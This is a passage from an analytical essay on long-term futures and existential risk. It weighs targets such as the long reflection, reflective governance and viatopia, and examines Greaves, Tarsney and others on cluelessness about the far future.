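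Even that overstates what people can learn from their own survival. Nobody can look back on a history in which humanity died out, so survivors see an unbroken record whether the hazard was high or low. Bostrom mentions this effect, the "anthropic shadow", as a reason to put less weight on humanity's record of surviving natural dangers.

People could instead study how a catastrophe might happen and estimate its probability. Bostrom warns that the chance of a serious mistake in the analysis may be much greater than the probability it arrives at. If the analysis gives one in a million, but has a one in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong, and the true risk in that case is 1 per cent, the overall risk is about

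0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000011,

or 11 times the stated figure. Better science might reduce this error, but nobody could reduce it by observing more extinctions.

Failures short of an existential catastrophe happen often enough to count. If a pathogen could end humanity only by getting past three barriers, such as laboratory containment, early detection and vaccines, people could measure how often each one fails. If each failed 1 per cent of the time and the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a million attempts. A war that closed laboratories and hospitals would make all three barriers much more likely to fail together. People could find some of these shared causes in records of near misses. But those records would cover only the technologies and institutions of their time, and existential security also depends on hazards in later centuries, when both will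 be different.

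## Can safety, open options and good judgement be combined in one target?

Humanity could reach existential security and still waste its future through bad decisions. It could also keep many options open without any good way of choosing between them. Three proposed targets therefore combine safety and open options with some means of deciding well.

### The long reflection

In Ord's plan, the long reflection comes after existential security. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects MacAskill's early descriptions of the idea. He imagined that once extinction risk was almost zero, perhaps ten billion people would spend 10,000 years working out what is valuable before settling other stars or committing civilisation to any one course. In another interview he suggested a million years.

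MacAskill's main reason for wanting a period of reflection is the history of moral error. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, so people today are probably making mistakes just as serious. MacAskill wants the reflection to lock in as little as possible, including any particular method of doing ethics. It would begin with things that seem good on almost any view, such as more intelligence, knowledge, empathy, time and cooperation. AI systems could supply arguments, but he thinks it would be reckless to tell them to work out what is right and then do it. If people never agreed, they could compromise, with part of civilisation pursuing art and ordinary flourishing while other parts pursued pure bliss.

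By Bostrom's reasoning about delay, spending 10,000 years on reflection would lose one part in 100,000 of a billion-year future. The reflection is worthwhile if it improves the future by more than that.

Danger during the wait matters far more than the delay. Suppose humanity faces a hazard of 0.1 per cent per century that it could escape by spreading out. If it stays put, its chance of surviving 100 centuries of reflection is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. The loss of nearly 10 per cent is thousands of times the loss from delay. Ord and MacAskill put security first for this reason. But a participant in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* worried that if most dangers are local, staying in one place to think could increase the risk.

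The long reflection gives the safe period a purpose, but the idea doesn't specify who takes part, which changes count as irreversible or how people would know they had finished. A fixed deadline might end the reflection too soon, while requiring everyone to agree might prolong it indefinitely.

### Good reflective governance

Cotton-Barratt thinks people have to get many decisions right to come close to the best future available, and that they almost certainly won't do so by luck. If there were twenty such decisions and people had an even chance of getting each one right, they would get them all right about once in a million attempts. With a process that was right 99 per cent of the time, they would get them all right 82 per cent of the time. He concludes that almost all great futures come from a process that consistently produces good decisions.

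"Aim for a great future" is still poor advice, because nobody can see that far ahead. In Cotton-Barratt's account, the future gets harder to predict the further ahead people look. The planning horizon, usually less than twenty years away, is roughly as far ahead as people can prepare for specific events. Beyond the foresight horizon, they can predict almost nothing about the effects of their actions. He thinks this second horizon is at most a thousand years away, and perhaps much closer.

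The exceptions are states that persist once the world has entered them. Cotton-Barratt calls them basins of attraction, a term from dynamical systems. A marble that rolls into a deep bowl will still be there much later, whatever path it took. Extinction is one such state, so preventing it before the foresight horizon has a predictable effect beyond that horizon. This is how he understands the case for maxipok.

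He thinks good reflective governance is another. People who decide well would see why it matters to pass the future on to successors who decide at least as well, so good governance would tend to maintain itself. Suppose each generation has a 1 per cent chance of damaging the process. If the damage can't be repaired, the process has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 generations. If each later generation has an even chance of repairing the damage, the process will be sound about 98 per cent of the time in the long run. The remaining threat is irreparable damage, and its probability has to fall over time, as the hazard does in existential security.

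Before the foresight horizon, people can then try to make existential catastrophe less likely and good reflective governance more likely. Cotton-Barratt would not try to finish building such governance within the planning horizon, because nobody yet knows what it has to contain. Reflective processes that miss what is valuable would also persist. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might reflect carefully on how to make them, and a reflective dictatorship might never discover what is valuable. If people chose a design now and left out something essential, they could get permanently stuck in a state like these.

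He worries less about including too much, since unneeded ingredients can be discarded through good reflection, though one bad ingredient might corrupt the rest. For now, he recommends changes that make a good process more likely without settling its form. These include more truth-seeking, cooperation and sincerity across society, tools that support them, and research into what good reflective governance would involve.

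This target is a state to aim for after safety, in which people keep avoiding disasters and also make good use of having avoided them. It doesn't require a separate period of thought, as the long reflection does, because people might keep reflecting as new questions arose. Its ingredients are unknown, as is the range of starting points that would lead to a good outcome. Cotton-Barratt suspects that this range is not extremely narrow, but presents this as an intuition. If a good outcome depends on a few particular values, a general increase in truth-seeking may not be enough.

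### Viatopia

MacAskill's newer proposal, viatopia, covers both of these. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as an intermediate stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. The name means "by way of this place". Similarly, lost travellers can see the sense in climbing to higher ground even if they don't know where they should end up.

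The long reflection would be one kind of viatopia. A longer version of the essay, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, mentions another, the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue their own ideals, people can leave any community, and none can impose its ideal on the rest. MacAskill no longer assumes that the intermediate state has to last long, because superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every field) could do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time.

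MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other ways of planning. Utopians describe an ideal society and try to build it, but many utopias since Plato's *Republic* now look dystopian, and our descendants would probably say the same of ours. Piecemeal reformers, whose approach Karl Popper defended, deal with the most urgent problems one at a time. He compares this to always stepping uphill, which may never lead to the highest hill if the route to it first goes down.

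He thinks piecemeal reform is inadequate when many huge problems arrive together. Society might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing down to gain wisdom and security. Solving the most pressing problem first could mean speeding up, even if that put the long-term future at risk. In calmer times the two approaches would often lead to the same choices, since a piecemeal reformer also wants peace, wealth and knowledge.

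To say what a society on the way to a great future would need, MacAskill adapts an idea from John Rawls. Rawls's primary goods are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. Societal primary goods would benefit a society whatever future its people were aiming for. MacAskill suggests five:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
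- enough coordination to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to benefit from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe.

A society also has to choose its direction, so MacAskill adds a wide range of possible futures, people who are able and willing to reflect on their values, debates in which better arguments tend to win, and decision procedures that help people achieve what they value. These arrangements have to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. MacAskill's list overlaps with Bostrom's four conditions, but he puts more emphasis on how people deliberate together.

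### Does "on track" give people anything to aim at?

The definition seems to restate the goal. Anyone who could tell whether a society was on track for a near-best future would hardly need a proxy. The precise version makes the difficulty clearer. As Forethought defines it, a society is a viatopia if

E[V] ≥ 0.5 × B,

where V is the value of its future and B is the value of a best feasible future. The probabilities are those that a highly intelligent, well-informed observer would assign. If extinction is worth zero, the test gives these results:

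| What the society can expect | Expected value, as a share of B | Viatopia? |
|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of a best feasible future, 40% chance of extinction | 60% | Yes |
| A certain future worth 45% of the best | 45% | No |
| 70% chance of a best feasible future, 20% chance of extinction, 10% chance of a future three times as bad as the best is good | 40% | No |
| An 80% chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10% of the best | 8% | No |

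The last row treats the figures from MacAskill's earlier work as exact, and on those figures the world today is a long way from viatopia. The first row shows that a society can pass the test with a 40 per cent chance of extinction, even though a very low risk of catastrophe is one of the societal primary goods. MacAskill has another definition for people who don't think value can be measured on a numerical scale. It would exclude the society in the first row, because it requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one.

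He answers the charge of circularity by saying that the definition only sets the standard, and people would aim at the goods on the list. We can estimate whether a policy will increase trade or make war less likely. But aiming at these goods makes it harder to be sure that the proxy tracks long-run value. Societal primary goods help a society achieve whatever it aims for, including bad aims, and a rich, peaceful and technologically advanced tyranny could have all five.

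The target therefore depends mostly on the conditions for steering, which are the hardest to assess. To check whether better arguments are winning, observers need some idea of which arguments those are. They could look at factual disputes that evidence has since settled, but moral disputes rarely end so clearly. MacAskill calls the whole list provisional and gives no weights. Like Bostrom's evaluation function, the list therefore can't yet rank two policies that each improve a different item. He promised later essays on what viatopia would look like in practice. Forethought's *William MacAskill*, a list of publications up to June 2026, shows none with "viatopia" in the title.

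A reader of Forethought's essay proposed "viatopia all the way down", a society that never treats any answer about how to live as final. This would bring viatopia close to good reflective governance, but it would also rule out some futures that need a permanent commitment, which might include the best one. Another reader questioned the word "we", arguing that most people are unwilling or unable to discuss how to live, and that those who do discuss it disagree.

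### Who keeps the options open?

Disagreement matters because one group can close options for everyone. If any company may claim distant stars, the first successful expedition takes a choice away from the rest of humanity. Some groups may also want options that nobody can safely have, such as a weapon able to kill everyone. A society that wants to keep its collective choices open therefore has to restrict individual ones, and someone has to enforce the restrictions.

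Over long periods the enforcement would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose 100 governments and companies could each start settling space, and a single launch would end the reflection. For the reflection to have at least an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, each one's chance of launching in any year must be below about one in 1.4 million. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, adds that once people expect somebody to break the agreement eventually, they have less to gain by waiting and more reason to go first. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could hold the agreement together.

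Building such institutions might settle the questions that the reflection was meant to consider. Stocker gives the example of nuclear war. Eliminating the risk might take a global government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and either would be a momentous political choice. Enhancing human intelligence so that people can reflect better would be another such choice. He thinks humanity can't remove every existential risk before it starts making irreversible decisions. The EA Forum's entry *Long reflection* raises the same difficulty for any plan with two separate stages, because reducing risk and keeping moral options open often conflict.

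Ord's answer is to enforce as little as possible. He rejects a politically uniform world with a single point of control, which could lead to global totalitarianism or lock in bad values. He guesses that security requires only the minimum binding rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. This is a reasonable aim for dangers that inspectors can find, such as stocks of fissile material. But for a pathogen that a few people could make in a small laboratory, even the minimum rules might be very intrusive.

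### Four ways to postpone permanent decisions

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), another essay by MacAskill, contains four concrete proposals for keeping options open. He warns that he has not examined them in depth and that some may prove harmful.

MacAskill proposes that major new laws and global institutions should expire unless people renew them, perhaps every 20 years. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to lapse after 19. Governments founded Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, under interim agreements. After five years they began negotiating permanent terms, which took effect four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. For AI, MacAskill suggests that a law might expire after a set amount of computation, since a great deal could happen in a single calendar year.

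Expiry dates make mistakes easier to correct but make lasting security harder to maintain. An institution that needs renewal every 20 years would face 500 renewals in 10,000 years. Even with a 99 per cent chance of passing each one, it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of never lapsing. A lapse need not be fatal if people can quickly restore the institution, but it would be if the institution was all that prevented somebody from releasing a lethal pathogen. Expiry dates are therefore better suited to decisions about ownership or government than to a ban on the most dangerous weapons.

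Delaying space settlement would protect options on the largest scale, because almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. Resources inside it matter sooner. The sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that captured much of it could outgrow all the others without fighting them. Forethought suggests rules that would take effect only once space industry reached, say, 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's economy. New treaties could also make travel beyond the solar system depend on international agreement. Such rules would be easier to agree on now, while the prospect seems remote, but governments also pay less attention to it for that reason. A delay would postpone any safety that distant settlements might provide, and it would reward whoever ignored the rules.

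A third aim, preventing autocracy, serves both open options and good judgement. Advanced AI could let a leader stage a coup without the officials and soldiers who might refuse to take part. Forethought suggests that developers train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and that armies buy AI from several suppliers. Other measures against autocracy could reduce safety. Speeding up AI development in democracies might keep autocracies from dominating the world, but it could also intensify an arms race. Spreading powerful technology among more groups makes it harder for any one of them to take control, but it also increases the number who might misuse it.

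The broadest proposal is to slow down an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems improve AI extremely fast. This would postpone many decisions at once and give institutions time to react. Governments might require safety tests, limit the number of new chips or power stations each year, or keep human approval as a necessary step in research. Slowing down helps with safety and judgement, but it can make it harder to keep options open. A country or project can go slowly without losing a race if it has a large lead, but that lead might also let it dominate everyone else. Forethought therefore prefers that the lead be held by a single country with divided power, a coalition of democracies with power balanced between them, or a fully global project.

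### The price of waiting

A slowdown also depends on rivals. Suppose two countries agree to go slowly, and each gains 3 units a year while both comply. A country that breaks the agreement gains 5 in the first year but only 1 a year afterwards, because its rival speeds up too. Keeping the agreement is better if, each year, the competition is more likely than not to continue for another year. MacAskill is hopeful partly because spying would reveal a secret acceleration and the other side could respond, and partly because leaders already in power have little to gain from an economy that doubles every six months.

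The calculation fails if one fast year gives a country a permanent lead, because its rival then can't respond. MacAskill acknowledges the temptation to seize such a lead, which is strongest when progress is fastest and a slowdown would be most useful. Careful actors who wait alone may leave the decisions to less careful ones. They might do better to offer their rivals a guaranteed share of the benefits. A guaranteed 80 per cent of a vast fortune has the same expected size as an 80 per cent chance of all of it, but most people would much rather have the guaranteed share.

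Waiting also harms people. When Bostrom counted only people who already exist, his model typically favoured delaying superintelligence by less than ten years. Stocker asks why 500 generations, roughly the length of a 10,000-year pause, should give up their own interests for people so distant from them. He quotes the nineteenth-century radical Alexander Herzen, who refused to treat living people as pillars for a floor on which others would one day dance.

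This objection is weaker if the pause covers only a few activities. A society could cure diseases and end poverty without settling other star systems, and MacAskill hoped that people would deal with such problems before the reflection began. But Ord includes genetic changes to human biology among the steps that people should first consider carefully, and some of those changes might save lives. A participant in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* doubted that anyone could fund Alzheimer's research while maintaining, for thousands of years, a ban on living past 120. They thought people could delay technologies that are expensive and offer individuals little. That makes a long delay far more plausible for interstellar settlement than for medicine.

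### Would a reflecting society ever finish?

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, argues that irreversible change is too common to prevent. Many small choices in the same direction add up within decades to changes that are extremely hard to undo, even if nobody makes a dramatic decision. To stop such changes for centuries, a global authority would have to interfere in ordinary life far more than it would to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. Hanson would call this authority a "world government", even if Ord prefers another name.

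He also expects people living through the pause to grow used to a static world of debate, and many to come to think it ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going for ever. For example, if 20 blocs all have to consent and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that they all agree is only 12 per cent. Further votes might succeed, but not if the blocs grow more attached to the pause in the meantime.

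One reply is that the reflection could allow many changes that are very hard to reverse, forbid only those that are irreversible in principle, and keep society's long-term direction guided by truth-seeking. Another participant in the discussion answered that the size of the sacrifice needed to reverse a change is what matters. If any sacrifice is acceptable, it isn't clear that anything short of extinction is irreversible. This is a serious problem for a rule that only classes changes as reversible or irreversible. A workable rule would have to set a limit on the sacrifice needed to undo a change, and people would have to choose that limit before they had learned from the reflection what was worth protecting.

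Other defenders of the long reflection argue that even an endless one would be better than extinction, or than unrestrained economic competition between software copies of human minds, which Hanson explored in *The Age of Em*. One participant preferred that competitive world to an endless reflection, so the dispute is partly about values. Others said that humanity has lived through very long periods with little change, and so may be better suited to a static world than we would guess from recent centuries.

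Stocker also doubts that the reflection would find an answer. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he thinks real values can be incompatible. Athens offered its citizens broad political participation and personal liberty, while Sparta offered discipline and service, and no society could fully have both. The compromise MacAskill suggests partly answers this objection, because a large universe has room for more than one kind of society. But groups would still have to agree on common rules, such as whether any society may create beings that suffer.

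A much shorter reflection would avoid many of these problems. Stocker cites estimates that all human thought so far amounts to about 10³⁶ operations and that a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² a second, enough to repeat the whole history of human thought in a millionth of a second. But he notes that people would still have to build the computer, and might make irreversible mistakes while building it. Philosophy may also need more than computation, since great works have often drawn on the pressures of a particular time and place.

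### What if nobody is steering?

All three targets assume that people who reach a good conclusion will be able to act on it. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how this could fail in an "evolutionary future", where competitive pressure pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Agriculture may have spread in this way. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Farming could therefore spread without humanity ever deciding to adopt it, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease.

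Something similar might happen in space. Suppose two groups of settlers start with equal resources. One uses everything it has to expand and doubles in size every 100 years. The other spends a little on art and leisure and doubles every 110 years. After 10,000 years at these rates, the first will hold 99.8 per cent of the total. Competition could also change people's values before they are able to choose their future.

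Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent this. A world government could forbid practices that are profitable but unwanted. Independent groups could coordinate, as the fishers of Alanya in Turkey did in the 1970s when they drew lots for fishing spots and rotated through them, with no outside authority. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that groups could safely ignore their competitors. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands had this protection until farming peoples could reach them by ship. If competition is certain to prevail without any of these conditions, then

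P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

With probabilities of 60, 50 and 50 per cent, the lower limit is 15 per cent. If the three probabilities are equal, each must be below about 22 per cent for the limit to fall under 1 per cent. These figures apply only if humanity avoids extinction and AI takeover long enough for competition to run its course. Assadi doesn't defend any particular estimate, but argues that people need very confident beliefs about the future to dismiss the possibility.

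Each condition would serve some parts of a composite target better than others. A world government could protect a period of reflection, but it could also become a tyranny, with no freer country left for its subjects to compare it with. It might also collapse, and even if that took a million years, competition would still shape nearly all of the next billion years. A strong defensive advantage would protect each group's freedom to choose, but would make it harder to stop a group from treating its own members terribly. It could also make the first claims to territory permanent.

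Coordination between independent groups avoids some of these dangers, and Assadi thinks it may be more promising than world government. Countries could deposit money that they would lose if they broke a treaty. Future technology might let them prove what they are doing without revealing secrets, though it might also make deception easier. Another reason for caution is that the more firmly someone believes competition determines history, the less they should expect to change its course.

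Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be. Competition largely produced present-day society, which contains much that people value. But practices can spread without being good, so the argument gives supporters of all three targets a reason to work on treaties and verification as well as moral philosophy.

### Starting from the wrong values

People who do manage to steer may begin with bad values. In discussing what values to give AI, Forethought argues that a somewhat mistaken method of moral inquiry may correct itself and eventually lead to the right view, while a mistaken moral view is more likely to persist. A good enough method should therefore be easier to find than a good enough set of values. This supports Cotton-Barratt's emphasis on the process and his preference for including too many ingredients rather than too few.

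A method can correct only the errors that it allows people to notice. Suppose a society accepts testimony about suffering from humans but never from digital minds. Its members could debate freely for 10,000 years and grow steadily more confident without ever hearing the evidence against their views. More time or intelligence might not help if the process excluded this testimony from the start.

Self-interest could also keep people from correcting the same kind of error. Stocker imagines a case in which humanity can reach the long reflection only by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI systems. Later philosophers would owe their security to that decision, and he suspects they might defend it as blindly as Aristotle defended slavery. To guard against this, the founders of the long reflection could admit critics who had gained nothing from the arrangement and give them a way to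 reopen its basic rules. The founders would then have to decide how easily anyone could reopen the rules that keep humanity safe.

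## Do these criteria escape our ignorance of the far future?

Anyone who recommends a proxy criterion is claiming that it tracks long-run value, and that claim is itself an estimate about the far future. If nobody can make such estimates, using a proxy doesn't avoid the problem, because people who no longer have to ask whether each treaty is good for the long run still have to ask whether survival, open options or careful reflection is good for it.

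### When unknown effects cancel out

In 2000 James Lenman used our ignorance of long-run effects as an objection to consequentialism, the view that an act's consequences determine whether it is right. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* (2009) explain that his argument starts from acts that affect which people will exist. Many important acts do this directly, and a great many trivial ones do it indirectly. Their consequences spread in ways nobody can trace, so the effects we can foresee are a tiny fraction of the total.

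*Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays both people by a few seconds, and they then delay others. Somebody who was going to conceive a child that day conceives a different one, and everything that child does is partly a result of the help. These effects don't fade over time, because each generation contains more people whose existence depends on the delay.

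An act's unforeseeable side effects don't reliably cancel out. Suppose an act has a foreseeable benefit of 10 and a million independent side effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. The side effects will typically add up to several hundred in one direction or the other, so the act has an almost 50 per cent chance of doing more harm than good. But the side effects' expected total is zero, so the act's expected value is still 10.

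Greaves thinks this answers the objection in simple cases. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does, so we should give the two stories the same probability.

This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, under which we assign equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Without restrictions, the principle leads to contradictions. If we know only that a book has a single-colour cover, we would assign red a probability of one half when the alternatives are "red" and "not red", but one tenth when we list ten colours. Greaves concludes that the principle needs restrictions, though nobody has fully worked them out. But rejecting it altogether would undermine ordinary statistical reasoning, including the kind doctors use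 to interpret medical trials.

### When they don't

In complex cases, we have some reasons to think that one act's long-run effects will be systematically better, other reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is the bed nets that GiveWell recommends. The standard calculation counts the young children saved from dying of malaria. But children who survive also add to the population and may have children of their own, while lower child mortality can change how many children other families have. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be harmful and that it would be beneficial. The total effect on other people could be much larger than the benefit to the children themselves.

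The principle of indifference doesn't help here, because the case for thinking the world overpopulated is not a mirror image of the case for thinking it underpopulated, as the two stories about the dictator were of each other. Greaves adds that no plausible principle requires us to give a claim a probability of 50 per cent whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make even the simple cases harder than she thinks.

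Bostrom's arguments about nanotechnology show how hard the weighing can be. The question is whether to give the field more money:

| New argument | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology could improve medicine, manufacturing and energy. | Fund it |
| It could also produce new weapons of mass destruction. | Don't fund it |
| Somebody will develop it anyway, so responsible people should do it first. | Fund it |
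| Responsible people are already ahead, so more money would only leave less time to prepare. | Don't fund it |
| Serious preparation will start only when a huge project does, and a project that starts earlier will take longer. | Fund it now |
| Superintelligence or universal surveillance could reduce the danger if it came first, and people will have to face the risks of those technologies anyway. | Oppose funding |
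| Opposition would alienate scientists who could help to add safeguards. | Work with them instead |

Bostrom calls such a sequence a deliberation ladder. Suppose each further argument has a 20 per cent chance of reversing the verdict. After five more arguments, the chance that today's verdict still stands is

½ × (1 + 0.6⁵) ≈ 54%.

He suggests that people who discover an apparently decisive argument should change their estimates by less than it seems to require, since more such arguments will probably follow. He thinks ladders like this are less common in private life because billions of people have tried to live well and learned from the results. Nobody has had such feedback about the next billion years.

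Adopting maxipok would not have ended this dispute, because from the second argument onwards the disagreement is mostly about which policy would reduce existential risk, and the conclusion keeps changing. Bostrom was also unsure about preventing smaller catastrophes. It seemed good to him, but a small disaster might prompt people to build safeguards against a larger one.

### States that last

The best defence of the proxies is the one Cotton-Barratt gave for maxipok, that preventing extinction has predictable effects because extinction is permanent. Ordinary forecasts, by contrast, lose accuracy quickly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions fell towards chance after about five years, although Tarsney notes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that they were still better than chance. The Global Priorities Institute's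 *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) cites work by Greaves and MacAskill on states that persist, and asks how many such states there are besides extinction.

Tarsney tests how far this reply can go. In his account, an attempt to make a lasting difference depends on four things:

- how much better the target state is than the alternative
- how much we can raise the chance of reaching it
- how long the target state would last
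- how long the alternative would have lasted.

The last condition is easy to overlook. If another civilisation would soon have replaced ours, preventing our extinction makes only a temporary difference.

His example compares two ways to spend a million dollars. Public health work would produce 10,000 years of healthy life. The other option is a project to help humanity survive the next thousand years. Tarsney assumes that if everyone worked on nothing else for those thousand years, they could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so the project raises the chance by p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He intends this as a very cautious figure. The project's value is

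p × ∫ (value on Earth + value per star × number of stars settled) × e⁻ʳᵗ dt.

The integral adds up value over all times t after the first thousand years, and r is the yearly rate of "nullifying events", which are later catastrophes that would destroy humanity anyway or new civilisations that would have taken its place. Once one occurs, it no longer matters whether the project succeeded. Tarsney assumes an average star supports 300 million people. In a second model, humanity stays on Earth with about today's level of wellbeing.

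The table gives the project's value as a multiple of the value of the public health work:

| Nullifying events per year | If people settle space | If people stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,200 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 449 billion | 1.2 |

If humanity stays on Earth, the project is better only when r is below about 1 in 83 million a year, a much stricter threshold than the 0.0135 per cent a year with settlement. But the threshold depends heavily on p. If the project raised the chance of survival by 10⁻¹⁰ and the future Earth supported a hundred times as much value, r could be as high as 0.6 per cent a year.

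Nobody knows r, and Tarsney argues that this uncertainty helps the project. Suppose there is only a one in 1,000 chance that people will settle space, and a further one in 1,000 chance that r is then one in a million or less. Together these have a probability of one in a million, and they contribute

10⁻⁶ × 47 million = 47

times the value of the public health work. The project wins even if all the other possibilities add nothing. But almost all of its advantage then comes from a one in a million possibility, and within that from a tiny chance that the money makes any difference. Tarsney says that the case could depend on a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. He concludes that the epistemic challenge is serious but not fatal, provided we are willing to let such small probabilities decide.

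Tarsney expects r to be higher for institutions and values than for survival, because a later government can repeal a good constitution, or pass the same reforms if ours fails to. In the model, this favours maxipok over criteria that depend on keeping a particular process of reflection intact, unless, as Cotton-Barratt hopes, that process tends to maintain itself.

### Lasting, but good or bad?

We can know how long an effect will last without knowing whether it will be good. The more confident we are that it will last, the more it matters whether it is good. In his main calculations, Tarsney assumes that each settled star adds value. If each star subtracted the same amount instead, the 47 million in the table would become about −47 million.

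For survival, the answer depends on disputes that the earlier arguments left open: how to weigh suffering against happiness, whether extra happy lives make the world better, and who would settle our region if humans died out. Suppose the future will contain either 10¹⁶ good lives or 10¹⁶ equally bad ones, and q is the chance that they will be good. Bostrom's cut of 10⁻⁸ in existential risk, if it applies to the whole of that future, is then worth

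(2q − 1) × 10⁸ lives.

The cut does as much good as saving 200,000 lives if q is 50.1 per cent, but as much harm as losing that many if q is 49.9 per cent. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish these two probabilities.

*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) works through a similar problem using the $250 billion biosecurity programme that Thorstad examined. In the strong version of the problem, we are completely ignorant about whether the distant future will be good, so good and bad futures are equally likely and their values cancel. The programme's benefits then come only from protecting the eight billion people alive now. The life-years at stake in an extinction fall from 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹¹, and each life-year saved costs 25,000 times as much. On five of the six estimates of biological risk, the programme becomes less cost-effective than the best global health charities. In the weaker version,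 a 50.1 per cent chance that the future is good is enough to make the programme more cost-effective than those charities on four of the six estimates.

The calculation is useful, but the strong version gives good and bad futures equal probabilities on the doubtful ground that every utopia has an equally plausible dystopia as its counterpart. Greaves uses this kind of symmetry argument for simple cases, and this case looks complex. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's reasons for expecting more happiness than suffering are not symmetrical with their critics' replies, so the dispute gives us no reason to set the probability of a good future at exactly 50 per cent, though those reasons don't justify 50.1 per cent either.

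Some work avoids this problem. In a passage that *Axiological Cluelessness* quotes, Greaves and MacAskill consider cases where advanced AI could lock in the direction of a civilisation that will last either way. Moving probability from a bad lock-in to a good one is valuable however likely the good one was to begin with. We only need to know which lock-in is better and which acts make it more likely, not whether the future is good overall. *Axiological Cluelessness* suggests that this kind of work may be harder than helping people in the near term.

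The size of the possible harm also matters. Bostrom allowed that maxipok could give the wrong answer if there were a large risk of a "hyper existential catastrophe", some hell far worse than extinction. It might then be right to accept slightly more existential risk to make that outcome less likely.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

So far we have been able to name the possible futures, even if we couldn't say how likely they were. But unforeseen discoveries have repeatedly changed history. The Global Priorities Institute's agenda includes the question of how people should act when they are unaware of what may matter most. Karl Popper argued that nobody can fully predict the growth of knowledge, because anyone who knew today what people will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. If history depends on such discoveries, we can't fully predict its course either.

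Suppose an altruist has listed all the consequences they can think of. They believe the list covers 60 per cent of the probability, and that the act is worth 10 on average in those cases. If its average value in the remaining cases is u, its total expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × u = 6 + 0.4u.

The act is good in expectation only if u is above −15, so to recommend it, the altruist has to make a claim about possibilities they have never considered.

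They could set u to zero on the grounds that unknown benefits and harms are equally likely. But the possibilities people have thought of may not be representative of the rest. Supporters of a plan tend to look for its benefits first, so the consequences they miss may be worse than the ones they find. In a 2025 series of essays, Anthony DiGiovanni argued that because of this kind of unawareness, people who care impartially about all consequences should suspend judgement about which acts are better overall.

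Extinction is a partial exception, because no unknown discovery could help or harm humans who no longer exist. But to say what extinction would prevent, we still have to estimate what those humans might have discovered and done.

### Would wiser successors solve the problem?

Since we know so little, we might leave the hard questions to people who will know more. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2013) gives the example of Socrates, who had no way to work out whether the Higgs boson exists but could encourage people to keep thinking. Similarly, an altruist in 1800 would probably have guessed wrong about which specific issues would matter centuries later, but might still have been right to promote peace, philosophical reflection and cooperative institutions.

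But like the option value of survival, this depends on how well our successors will choose, so it also requires an estimate about the far future. The main risk the essay raises is that they will be highly intelligent but won't care about what we care about. People who think that preventing suffering matters far more than anything else have a particular reason to worry, because a wiser majority might still spread life, and suffering with it, across space. According to the essay, wisdom should help even them, since wise people should be more willing to compromise with minorities. That is plausible, but it is still a prediction about politics in the far future.

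We can rely on successors in two ways. We can make it more likely that there will be any, which is good only if survival is good, and that is uncertain. Or we can help whoever will hold power make better decisions. Like shifting probability from a bad lock-in to a good one, this can be valuable whether or not the future is good overall, so it is more robust than only preserving the option to choose.

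Even if we aim only to help future people make better decisions, we still have to predict whether what we do today will have that effect. Better education might make people wiser, but it might also speed up research, so that dangerous weapons arrive before people are wise enough to control them. Bostrom called building civilisation's capacity to deliberate "robustly desirable", but accepted that another crucial consideration could prove him wrong.

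### What should someone do?

The answer depends partly on what a rational person does when the evidence doesn't point to any particular probability.

On the orthodox view, decision-makers settle on a precise figure for q and maximise expected value, so cluelessness creates no special obstacle. If their best estimate of q is 50.1 per cent, they should support the cut in existential risk, and the criteria remain useful as summaries of their estimates. Greaves thinks this view may be right. She points out that people face the same kind of uncertainty when they choose a career, have children or vote on a war, and most of them manage to decide.

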